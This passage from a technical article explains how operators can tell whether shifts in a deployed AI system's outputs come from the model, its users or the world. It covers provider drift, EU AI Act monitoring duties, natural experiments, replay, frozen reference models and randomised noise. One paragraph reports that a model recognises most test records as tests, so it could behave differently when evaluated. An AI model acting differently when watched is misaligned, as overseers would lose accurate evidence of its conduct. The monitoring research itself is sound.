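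The prompts came from a file, so neither users nor changes in the world could have altered them. The change must therefore have come from what OpenAI's service returned under that model name. However, the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, so Facchini relies on the saved code to identify it. The outputs also cannot show what, if anything, OpenAI deliberately changed.

Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which a provider runs the same model differently, from product drift, in which the name comes to refer to another model or the provider withdraws the model. New safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure can cause version drift. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.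 Product drift occurred on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google disclosed the switch in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

A version log can mislead when a supplier changes a model without changing its version name. For example, the assistant's operator might rent its model from a supplier that changes a default setting in June, raising the share of requests that receive a verdict from 50% to 60%. The log would show the same version name all year, so an analyst relying on it would look for the cause among the users or in the outside world. Calculating the share of verdicts directly would reveal the rise, but a shift in topics could also raise it, and the unchanged version name would seem to support that wrong explanation. Methods that use release dates to identify causes can fail for the same reason, because they need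 the date on which the model's behaviour changed, and the log doesn't record it.

Recording the model name returned with each response is worthwhile but may not be enough to explain drift. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the returned name stayed the same. Facchini ran the full test only once on each occasion, and so cannot rule out ordinary variation between runs as the cause.

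Operators also cannot count on a warning before a model is changed or retired. Facchini found stated notice periods of up to six months for retiring a model, but no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. In both cases where the study could compare stated notice with actual notice, the provider gave three months instead of six.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act directly addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that a system's possibly biased outputs will affect its later inputs, and must take suitable steps to mitigate any such loops.

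One part of Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers cases where a model's outputs affect the data that later train it. It does not clearly cover the a, b example, in which the model stays fixed but its verdicts change what users ask. Another part requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness requirement as resilience against disruptions to performance. An assistant could meet that standard while making its users more dependent on it.

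Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by actively and systematically collecting, documenting and analysing data on performance throughout each system's lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*, a law firm's copy of the provision). The data must allow providers to evaluate whether the system still complies with the law. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the duties would cover an AI interviewer like Zara in the EU. They would not normally cover a general assistant that people ask for personal advice.

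The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring. For other high-risk systems, mainly those in regulated products, they apply from August 2028. Article 15 follows this timetable. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but its duties also apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they will probably begin at the same time. It requires each provider to have a written monitoring plan, and *Article 72*, a guide to the provision, gives 2 September 2027 as the deadline for the Commission's guidance and template. The earlier wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the template.

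A provider could collect extensive performance data under Article 72 and still be unable to explain drift. If the model always gave the same kind of reply to the same kind of case, the records would have the same gap as the assistant's log, however long the provider kept them.

This could make it hard to demonstrate compliance with Article 15(4). To show that it has reduced a feedback loop as far as possible, a provider needs some estimate of how strongly outputs affect later inputs, which in the assistant's case is the coefficient b. The provider can take precautions without that estimate, such as not training the model on outcomes it influenced. But this blocks only the path through retraining, and users may still change in response to the model's outputs.

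According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring should help providers improve their systems and take corrective action in time. Which action to take often depends on the cause of the problem. Article 72's duty to collect data does not prevent providers from planning experiments as part of their monitoring, and the Commission's template could encourage such experiments. It could also have providers record the exact model configuration and who or what produced each score, which would at least make changes in the model and in measurement easier to detect.

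A provider that builds on another company's model can record only the changes it knows about. Facchini points out that the Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it throughout its lifetime but leaves the underlying model under the other company's control. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model.

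## Natural experiments from model releases and decision thresholds

Companies replace their models on particular dates, and institutions turn scores into decisions at fixed cut-offs. They rarely do either to learn about drift, but both can leave records of similar people who received different outputs. Researchers call this a natural experiment. It can separate a model's effect from a change in the world only if nothing else important differed between the people compared.

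### The variety of users' ideas before and after a new GPT

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used model version changes to look for a feedback loop in people's beliefs. They suggest that language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to users who take the model for an independent authority, and then relearn them from users who now hold them more confidently. In their mathematical model, an AI gives each person's belief weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief weight λ₂. The group settles on a false belief if the number of people times λ₁λ₂ is more than 1. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1.

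The researchers looked for signs of this in real use by measuring the variety of ideas in users' messages on WildChat, a free service that offered OpenAI's GPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. The data covered 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, because most of these came from software rather than people.

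A language model listed the concepts in the conversations, about 5.4 million in all, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with narrow groups inside broader ones. Any two concepts u and v have a smallest group that contains both. If the whole tree has |T| concepts and that group has |T(u,v)|, the measure, called lineage diversity, is

D = 1 − log E[|T| / |T(u,v)|] / log |T|,

where E is the average over random pairs of concepts from users' messages. D is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair's smallest shared group has a thousand members, the ratio is 1,000 and D = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

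Repetition has a large effect on this measure. Suppose that, in the same tree, one concept accounts for 1% of all mentions and every other pair is unrelated. Two random mentions will then match once in 10,000 times, which is enough to lower D from 1 to 0.67. A craze for one topic could therefore lower D without narrowing anybody's views. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the service's own description of its data, reports 3,903 uses of a single prompt for getting around the models' restrictions, from only 211 users. The filter for repeated openings should catch exact copies of such a prompt, but not reworded ones.

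Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to test the effect of new model versions. This design fits one curve to the data before a version switch and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly on that date. For example, if diversity fell by 0.001 a week before the switch and by 0.003 a week after it, the kink would be −0.002. The researchers argue that outside influences nearly always change smoothly, so they should not change the slope abruptly on the day of a switch. They used the dates when WildChat switched versions, usually some time after OpenAI's release, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of launch publicity.

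They repeated each test with five alternatives to the main measure, which used either a different formula or a different choice of conversations or concepts. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if nothing had really changed.

| Test | Main measure of diversity | The five alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell (p < 0.05) | Generally fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose (p < 0.05) | Mixed |
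| Switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Turned downward (p < 0.05) | Generally turned downward |
| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Turned downward (p < 0.05) | All turned downward (p < 0.05) |
| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Turned downward (p < 0.05) | Four turned downward, only one with p < 0.05, and one turned upward (p = 0.06) |
| Individual heavy users after version switches | Lower (p = 0.07) | All lower, two with p < 0.05 |

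The last test followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the results did not come from a change in who was using the service. Its controls included each user's identity, language and typical conversations, and it had usable data on 181 people for the main measure. It supports the kinks only indirectly, because it estimated how far the level of diversity dropped after each switch, allowing for a steady trend over time, whereas the kink design looks for a change in the trend itself.

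### What else changed on WildChat

The GPT-4 data have a gap of about four months, which Qiu and colleagues could not explain. According to Zhao and colleagues, WildChat suspended its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money. Because of the gap, one of the four version switches could not be tested, and the year's GPT-4 trend combines data from users before and after the break, who may have been different people.

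The gap may also have affected the results for GPT-3.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute a sharp fall in toxic replies mainly to an OpenAI update on 27 June 2023. The dates suggest that this was the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613. If so, GPT-4 disappeared from the service very soon afterwards, and some of its users probably moved to GPT-3.5 and wrote about different topics. A curve fitted to the following months would include their messages, so the change in users is a plausible alternative explanation for the most consistent result in the table.

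The fall in toxic replies also suggests another way a new version could change the mix of topics. Most of users' toxic messages were sexual. If the new version refused more of these requests, some users would have left or asked for something else. The model would have caused that change, but not by reinforcing anybody's beliefs. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deploying one chatbot instead of another from the effect of a single feature, such as incivility. Even a perfect comparison around a release date identifies only the effect of the whole replacement, because refusals, style and knowledge all change together.

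The hypothesis also requires users' beliefs to reach the next model through its training data. Qiu and colleagues accept that OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat conversations, and assume instead that these resemble GPT use in general. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and Zhao and colleagues think most of its users probably had links to the IT industry. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that, among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. If the new GPT versions learned mainly from other kinds of people, they may still have changed WildChat's users, but the data would not show a loop that feeds those users' own beliefs back to them.

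Hicke and Tomlinson also found that simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations between April and September 2024, mainly because newcomers had different habits. Individual users changed much less. The mix of uses in WildChat also shifted, with text generation rising from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations between spring 2023 and summer 2024. An analyst who follows individuals can distinguish changing habits from changing membership, but still has to find out whether the model attracted the new members.

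Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. The pattern fits their hypothesis, but it also fits a change in users, a change in what the models refused to do, or some combination of these.

### Students on either side of a cut-off

A decision threshold lets researchers compare people at the same time, which avoids many of these problems. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that predicted which students would fail to graduate on time. The state ran it from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system gave each student an estimated probability of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students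 first. If schools did so and their help worked, the high-risk labels would be self-negating.

The system added a margin, about 0.03 for nearly everyone, to each student's score and labelled the student high-risk if the total was below 0.785. A score of 0.754 therefore usually meant high risk, while 0.756 meant moderate risk. Officials had chosen the threshold to balance the number of students in each category. The researchers compared the graduation rates of nearly identical students on either side of the threshold, using the regression discontinuity design from the earlier bank loan example.

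Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the threshold, the high-risk label raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have raised the rate considerably, left it unchanged or lowered it slightly. The moderate-risk label raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

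The comparison passed the usual checks. Scores did not bunch on one side of the threshold, and students on both sides had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools. The estimate was less stable, rising to 5.7 points when the researchers halved the range of scores around the threshold and falling to 2.4 when they doubled it. Both intervals again included zero.

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the system's predictions helped to forecast graduation once the student's other characteristics were known. Adding the predictions raised the forecasts' score only from 0.862 to 0.863, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this test needs overlap, and the only source of it here was the yearly retraining of the model, which the researchers acknowledge may not have provided enough.

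The estimate of 4.8 points applies to students who scored about 0.755. A student who scored 0.3 might have gained much more from extra help, or might have had problems that no school counsellor could solve. Nobody with that score received a moderate-risk label, so there is no one to compare them with. If the estimate applied to all students with a high-risk label, about 11% of the total, the labels would have added roughly half a percentage point to the state's graduation rate.

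This limit matters because the system's largest errors were far from the threshold. It consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. For example, white students with scores around 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. Effective help prompted by the labels might explain some of this gap, but schools might also have improved since the training data were collected, or the model might have been badly calibrated from the start. An estimate for students at 0.755 cannot show how much each contributed.

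Even near the threshold, the comparison estimates the effect of receiving one label rather than the other, not the effect of having the system at all. If a counsellor spent less time with a student just above the line to help one just below it, the gap between them would overstate the total benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. A small effect could therefore mean either that the help didn't work or that students never received it.

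### What makes a release or cut-off usable

An analyst needs the exact rule that determined who got which output, or the exact date the outputs changed. The date in a press release may be the wrong one to use if users got the new model later. A date is also less useful if the company chose it because demand was already changing.

Nothing else that affects the outcome should change at the release or the cut-off. But companies often launch a new model together with a redesigned app, a lower price or an advertising campaign. A cut-off has the same problem if it triggers several decisions. If Wisconsin had also used 0.785 to award free bus passes, the graduation rates would have reflected the combined effect of the passes and the label.

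People must not react in advance, either. If a company announces in May that a better assistant is coming in June, some users will save their questions for it. Requests will then dip in May and jump in June, exaggerating the new assistant's effect. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) formally assumes no anticipation in its study of news sites that blocked AI companies' web crawlers.

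Analysts can test a method by applying it to placebo dates, on which nothing happened. Suppose diversity falls by one point in the first month, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. Straight lines fitted before and after any date in this period will have different slopes, even though the decline accelerated smoothly. More flexible curves reduce this problem but do not remove it. If the slope changes as much at placebo dates as at releases, the changes at releases are not evidence that the releases had an effect.

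*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows why checking earlier trends is worthwhile. It examined a site that had adapted some of its pages to attract visitors from ChatGPT. Between January and May 2026, visits from ChatGPT grew 6.1-fold on those pages, but they also grew 3.5-fold on the site's other pages because ChatGPT was sending more people to the site. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effect of about 1.75. However, the ratio of visits between the two groups had already risen from 0.95 to 2.02 between July and October 2025. The same calculation for those months would give an apparent effect of 2.1, larger than the one the study estimated.

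### Why a staggered release is stronger

When a company switches all its users at once, no group remains to show what would have happened without the switch. A release that reaches some regions before others provides that comparison. In the earlier example, the assistant went from giving verdicts on 50% of requests to 80%, and weekly growth rose from 2% to 8%. If the world stayed the same, the number of extra requests per verdict, b, was 0.2.

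Suppose that only the north got the new version in June, and that growth in the south rose from 2% to 4% at the same time. If outside causes affected both regions equally, they account for two of the north's six extra points. That leaves four for the release, so b is 0.04/0.3, or about 0.13. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the release, growth would have changed by the same amount in both regions. If the south gets the new version in September and its growth then rises by four points, the evidence that the release raised growth is stronger, because an outside cause would have had to affect each region just as the new version arrived there.

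*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a release of this kind. The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers compared the countries and found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make the petitions more successful.

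However, comparisons between countries can understate a change's effect if some of the people counted as exposed to it were not. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used the fact that Google introduced its AI summaries in different countries at different times. The Wikipedia data gave each article's language but not the reader's country, so the study treated English Wikipedia as the group exposed to the summaries. About 40% of its traffic came from the United States, so if the summaries reduced visits by 10% there and had no effect elsewhere, total visits would fall by only 4%. Similarly, when Italy banned ChatGPT, some Italians could still reach it through virtual private networks, and *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that this would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was.

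A staggered release can also mislead if its effect grows over time. Suppose the new version adds two points to growth for the first three months and four points after that. When the south switches in September, its growth rises by two points, but so does growth in the north, where users have had the new version since June. An analyst who uses the north as the comparison group will conclude that the release had no effect. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of AI coding tools, warns of this bias. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), which studies the effect of AI releases on electricity demand, avoids it by comparing each region only with regions that have had no recent release of their own. For an assistant, no such regions remain once everyone has the new version.

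### When users respond slowly

Sudden effects are the easiest to attribute, because few other things happen on the same day. Effects that depend on people changing their habits take longer to appear. If a release eventually adds six points to weekly growth, but the increase builds up evenly over 26 weeks, less than one point will have appeared after four weeks. The analyst has to wait months for the rest, and in that time layoffs, school holidays and competitors' releases may also affect growth.

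After a single global release, a slow climb caused by new habits can look the same as one caused by a weakening job market. This was part of the difficulty with the months-long rise in Claude's feedback data. A kink design can be used to detect the start of the climb without waiting for the end, but in this example growth increases by only about 0.2 points a week, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

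A staggered release helps here too, because a climb caused by the new version should begin three months later in the south than in the north, while a national trend should begin in both at once. But the company has to keep the regions on different versions long enough for the effect to appear. An eleven-week gap may be ample for studying how people write petitions, but it would reveal little about dependence on advice if that dependence takes a year to develop.

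## Experiments that hold the inputs or the model fixed

An operator who can run the model at will can give the same inputs to two versions, or give inputs from different months to one version, instead of relying on a suitable release date or cut-off. Three tools do this.

| Tool | What stays the same | What varies | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set, run repeatedly | The inputs, chosen once | The model, if anyone has altered it | Whether the model's replies have changed |
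| Replay | Real inputs from the log | The version that answers them | How the old and new versions differ on requests people actually made |
| Frozen reference model | One version of the model | The inputs, as users send them | Whether requests have changed in ways that affect that version's replies |

### Asking the same questions again

Facchini's investment prompts were a fixed test set, sent to the same named model a year apart. If the scoring also stays the same, a lasting change in the replies must come from the model or the service that runs it.

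These tests can be very cheap. A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded these probabilities every hour for more than four months from 189 services that give developers access to models. By the study's estimate, its test costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use far more text. It compared each set of 24 samples with the previous 24, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. This rule suits sudden changes, but a model that changed in small steps over several months might never trigger it, because each comparison covers only two days. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become, for example, more likely to tell people to leave their jobs.

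To find that out, the operator has to score full replies, which vary by chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent the same prompts to two models 20 or 30 times to measure this variation. Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of giving a verdict on each of 100 test prompts. The share of verdicts will typically differ by about seven percentage points between two runs, even if the model hasn't changed, so a real rise from 50% to 60% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Running each prompt 25 times would reduce the typical difference to 1.4 points.

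The overall share can also hide a change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore compares versions request by request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering or declining. If a new version stops giving verdicts on a tenth of the prompts and starts giving them on another tenth, the overall share of prompts that get verdicts stays the same, but D is 20%. The formula assumes that each version always makes the same choice for a given request. If the choice is random, D can be large without any model change, since two runs of a model that has a 50% chance of giving a verdict on each prompt will disagree on about half of the prompts. The operator should therefore also compare the old version with itself. D also doesn't count changes within an outcome type, such as a verdict changing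 from "stay" to "quit".

A fixed test set becomes less representative as usage changes. For example, a set written before people began uploading employment contracts contains none, so it cannot show how a new version handles them. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. When the test cases change, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) advises running the old version on the new cases too, because otherwise a lower score caused by harder cases would look like a decline in the model.

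Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A fixed test could therefore show no change while the model's behaviour towards users changed.

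### Replaying real requests

Replay means running logged inputs through a different model version to see what it would have produced. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI cut off ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. The researchers used an automated grader with fixed instructions to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, both in these replies and in the new model's real conversations after release.

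In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before was right in 7. But replay's forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the rates would not change.

The harassment results show why an operator should replay the old version as well as the new one. GPT-5.2 produced 56.0 cases per 100,000 replies in real use, but only 37.6 when the researchers replayed it on its own conversations. GPT-5.4 produced 36.5 when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.2's real rate would suggest an improvement of about a third, but almost all of the difference came from differences between the replay set-up and the live service. After GPT-5.4's release, its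 real rate was 63.4.

Another category, emotional reliance, covers replies that encourage harmful dependency. Its real rate rose from 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, although replay had predicted 10.6. One possible explanation is that people brought different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of such a shift by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from both periods, keeping the model and set-up the same. The change of conversations altered the rate by no more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so it cannot explain the whole threefold gap between the forecast and the real rate. At least some of the gap must come from the replay set-up.

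Replay is harder for agents, which use tools such as search engines or code editors. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay in which the new model receives exactly the tool results that the old one received. This keeps the inputs constant, but *Agentic Behavior Engineering* points out that the recorded results are no longer valid once the new version does something the old one did not. If the old agent looked up flights and the new one looks up trains, the log contains no train times. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the missing results, using the original record, the relevant code and examples of past tool results. A separate model then judged pairs of real and simulated records and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all this help, close to the 50% expected from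 guessing, and 11.6% of the time when it did not.

### Keeping an old version running

A frozen reference model receives copies of live requests, but users never see its replies. Its weights, instructions and settings stay the same, so a lasting change in its replies means the inputs have changed. In a holdout, by contrast, randomly chosen people use the old version.

In the earlier example, the assistant gave verdicts on 40% of career questions and 80% of purchase questions, and career questions fell from three quarters of the total to half. Suppose the company also released a new version that gives verdicts on 60% of career questions and still 80% of purchase questions. The live assistant's verdict rate rises from 50% to 70%. The frozen old version's rate rises from 50% to 60% on the same requests, so the change in topics accounts for ten percentage points and the new version for the other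 ten.

The comparison works only if the reference is frozen, which is hard to guarantee when another company runs the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' work, treats resending a prompt to such a model a month later as a new experiment. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping a downloadable model on its own computers. Any unchanged model can help the operator detect a change in the inputs, but the operator needs the version that the live model replaced to see what the update did.

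In a long conversation, the frozen reference model's input includes the live model's earlier replies. If a new live version flatters people in its first four replies, the reference model may answer the fifth message differently even though users are typing the same things. Limiting the comparison to replies to users' first messages avoids this, provided the system adds no stored facts from earlier conversations.

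Comparing live rates before and after a release is a poor substitute for a reference model. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between successive models. Some of this variation may have come from the users, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. A reference model with frozen instructions could have helped separate the effect of the users from that of the instructions.

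### How much of an improvement came from the users?

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) used replay to measure how people adapt to a better model. In December 2023, they asked people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which model they had. Each wrote at least ten prompts in up to 25 minutes, and the best-performing fifth of participants earned $8 on top of their $4 payment. The analysis covered 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

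The researchers scored each image by its similarity to the target, using a neural network that represents similar images with similar lists of numbers. Images from DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than those from DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations. DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and this gap widened over time. Since users were randomly assigned to a model, the model must have caused the difference in prompts.

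To separate the two sources of improvement, the researchers ran each group's prompts through the other group's model. Let Q(M, P) be the average quality when model M receives prompts P, with 1 for old and 2 for new. Their formula is then

Q(M₂, P₂) − Q(M₁, P₁) = [Q(M₂, P₁) − Q(M₁, P₁)] + [Q(M₂, P₂) − Q(M₂, P₁)].

The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from giving the old prompts to the new model. The second is the prompting effect, the further gain from giving the new model prompts written for it. The model effect was 0.0084, about 51% of the total, and the prompting effect was 0.0079, about 48%. The shares do not add up to 100% because the researchers estimated each effect separately.

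They also reran the original combinations of prompts and models, in case OpenAI had changed the models since the experiment. OpenAI had updated its content filters, and a few prompts now produced fewer images or none.

GPT-4's automatic rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, apparently because it added details that were not in the target picture. If an operator switched on such a feature without recording it, users would get worse images from the same prompts, but the log would show the same image model. For a replay to be useful, the log therefore has to record both the text the user typed and the text that reached the image model.

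In a second experiment in 2025, 1,857 people designed logos, and an AI judge compared the results. The model effect accounted for about 93% of the gain. The prompting effect accounted for about 7% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People again wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3, so a visible change in users' behaviour may have little effect on the outcome.

### When the split depends on the order

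The 51% and 48% depend on a choice in the formula, which changes the model first and the prompts second. Suppose an operator has measured the quality of all four combinations exactly:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| New model | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The total gain is 0.20. If we change the model first, quality rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the model accounts for 0.10, or 50% of the gain, and the prompts account for the rest. If we change the prompts first, quality rises only to 0.62, and the new model then adds 0.18, or 90% of the gain.

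The new prompts add 0.10 with the new model but only 0.02 with the old one. The extra 0.08 appears only when the new model and the new prompts are used together. An operator could split it equally, which would attribute 0.14 to the model and 0.06 to the prompts, but this is an accounting rule and does not identify the cause. More data would not settle how to divide it, because the operator already knows all four numbers.

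The right order depends on the decision. If the operator wants to know how much a new model will help before users adapt to it, the answer is 0.10. If users have already adapted, a rollback would immediately lower quality by 0.18, from 0.80 to 0.62. Quality might then slip to 0.60 as users returned to their old prompts.

Jahani and colleagues calculated their headline split of the gain only by changing the model first and then the prompts, but they also reported the result needed to calculate it in the opposite order. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 improved DALL-E 2's score by only 0.0020, so changing the prompts first would attribute about 12% of the gain to the prompts and about 88% to the model. The 0.0020 estimate is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.56 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.005 to 0.009, so the prompts' share in this order could be anything from less than zero to about half.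 The researchers take the small improvement as a sign that better prompts help only if the model can use the extra detail, and they acknowledge that the two effects may interact. In the logo experiment, the order hardly matters because the new prompts made little difference to either model.

The same problem affects the frozen reference model in the verdict example. Using that model, the operator attributed ten points of the rise to the new version and ten to the change in topics. If the operator instead replays last year's questions through the new version, the verdict rate is 65%, so the operator would attribute 15 points to the new version and five to the topics.

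### What the inputs cannot reveal

Suppose a user asked whether to quit a job, the old assistant said yes, and the user then asked for help with a resignation letter. In a replay, the new assistant asks what is wrong with the job. The logged request for a letter no longer follows from the conversation, and nobody knows what the user would have typed instead. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying only one reply at a time. In early tests, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of misbehaviour rates. Those forecasts concern the model's replies, but an operator who wants to know whether users are becoming dependent needs to know what people do after the reply. A simulated user would only reflect the assumptions built into the simulation.

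In the a, b example, replay measures the verdict rate k for each version, but not b, the effect of verdicts on later requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when a system assigns programming tasks to different models, the choice of model can change which tasks people submit, and replaying old tasks cannot fully capture this. It recommends testing on a later period that nobody used during development, then running the new system alongside the live one before giving it real work.

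A frozen reference model's outputs reflect changes in who uses the system and what they ask, but they cannot show whether the world or the live model caused those changes, because the reference model receives the same requests in either case. Replay and fixed tests cannot show the cause either, because they hold the inputs constant and so exclude the change that needs explaining.

Jahani and colleagues could attribute the longer prompts to the model only because they assigned the models at random during the same week. If they had compared DALL-E 2 users from one year with DALL-E 3 users from the next, they could have run the same replay and calculated the same two effects. But the longer prompts might then have come from people who had learned to write them elsewhere, and the "prompting effect" would have included a change in the world.

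## Experiments that randomise who or what is exposed to the model

Random assignment can separate changes in the world from changes the model causes in its users, which replay and frozen models cannot do. Suppose the assistant's operator randomly assigns users to a version that gives verdicts or one that asks questions. Layoffs in March, school holidays and a competitor's launch affect both groups, and may increase requests for decisions in both. But if requests rise faster in one group, by more than chance would produce, the versions must have caused the difference.

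An operator can randomise the model's outputs a little at a time, or keep whole groups of people on different versions of it for months or years.

### Adding known noise to the output

In the a, b example, the assistant gave verdicts on a fixed share k of requests, so the records determined only the sum a + bk. Suppose the operator now adds a random amount e(t) to the number of verdicts each week and records it:

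y(t) = k x(t) + e(t).

Putting this into the equation for the next week's requests gives

x(t+1) = (a + bk) x(t) + b e(t) + w(t).

The coefficient b now also appears on its own, multiplying e(t). A random number generator chose e(t), so it is independent of the job market, this week's requests and the noise w(t). Adding e(t) is a simple form of external excitation. The analyst regresses next week's requests on this week's requests and e(t). The coefficient on e(t) estimates b, and subtracting bk from the old sum, a + bk, gives a.

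As with chance variation in the verdict rate, the world, feedback and damping accounts now predict different numbers of requests.

To see how precise the estimate is, subtract (a + bk) x(t) from next week's requests, which leaves b e(t) + w(t). The estimate of b then equals the true value plus an error of

Σ e(t) w(t) / Σ e(t)².

Let s_e and s_w be the standard deviations of e and w. With n independent observations, the numerator is typically about s_e s_w √n and the denominator about n s_e², so the standard error is about

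s_w / (s_e √n).

If s_w = 1 and s_e = 0.1, a standard error of 0.05 requires √n = 200, or 40,000 observations. At one observation a week, that would take about 770 years. But the operator could treat each user as a separate loop and collect 40,000 observations in one week. For example, it could give one extra verdict to a random 0.5% of users and one fewer to another 0.5%, which would make s_e equal to 0.1 and alter the replies to only 400 people.

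If the estimate were 0.2, the 95% interval for b would be about 0.1 to 0.3, which would rule out both the world account and the damping account. Without verdicts, requests would shrink by 3% to 13% a week. This individual estimate would still miss requests that a verdict generates by word of mouth.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for detecting feedback in a search engine's predictive models. In its example, a classifier learns that news stories get many clicks. The engine features the results that the classifier rates as news, so they get more clicks, and the classifier then gives them a higher probability of being news. The researchers add noise to each prediction before other systems use it, then test whether the noise affects later predictions. If it does, there is feedback, even if nobody knows how it occurs. Switching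 the classifier off would be a more direct test, but other software may depend on it so heavily that nobody knows what the system should do without it.

Wager and colleagues also show why the regression should include this week's requests. Suppose weekly requests per user have a standard deviation of 3, but only 1 after adjusting for the previous week's requests. A regression on e alone would need 360,000 observations instead of 40,000 for the same precision.

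Their pilot study added artificial feedback to about 50,000 logged cases instead of running a live test, and the method recovered the feedback's general shape. However, the method cannot recover the constant part of the feedback. It can show how later predictions change when today's are slightly higher or lower, but not what would have happened if the model had never published any. Similarly, the assistant's operator would learn the effect of slightly more or fewer verdicts. To predict the effect of removing them all, the operator would have to assume that each verdict has the same effect however many there are.

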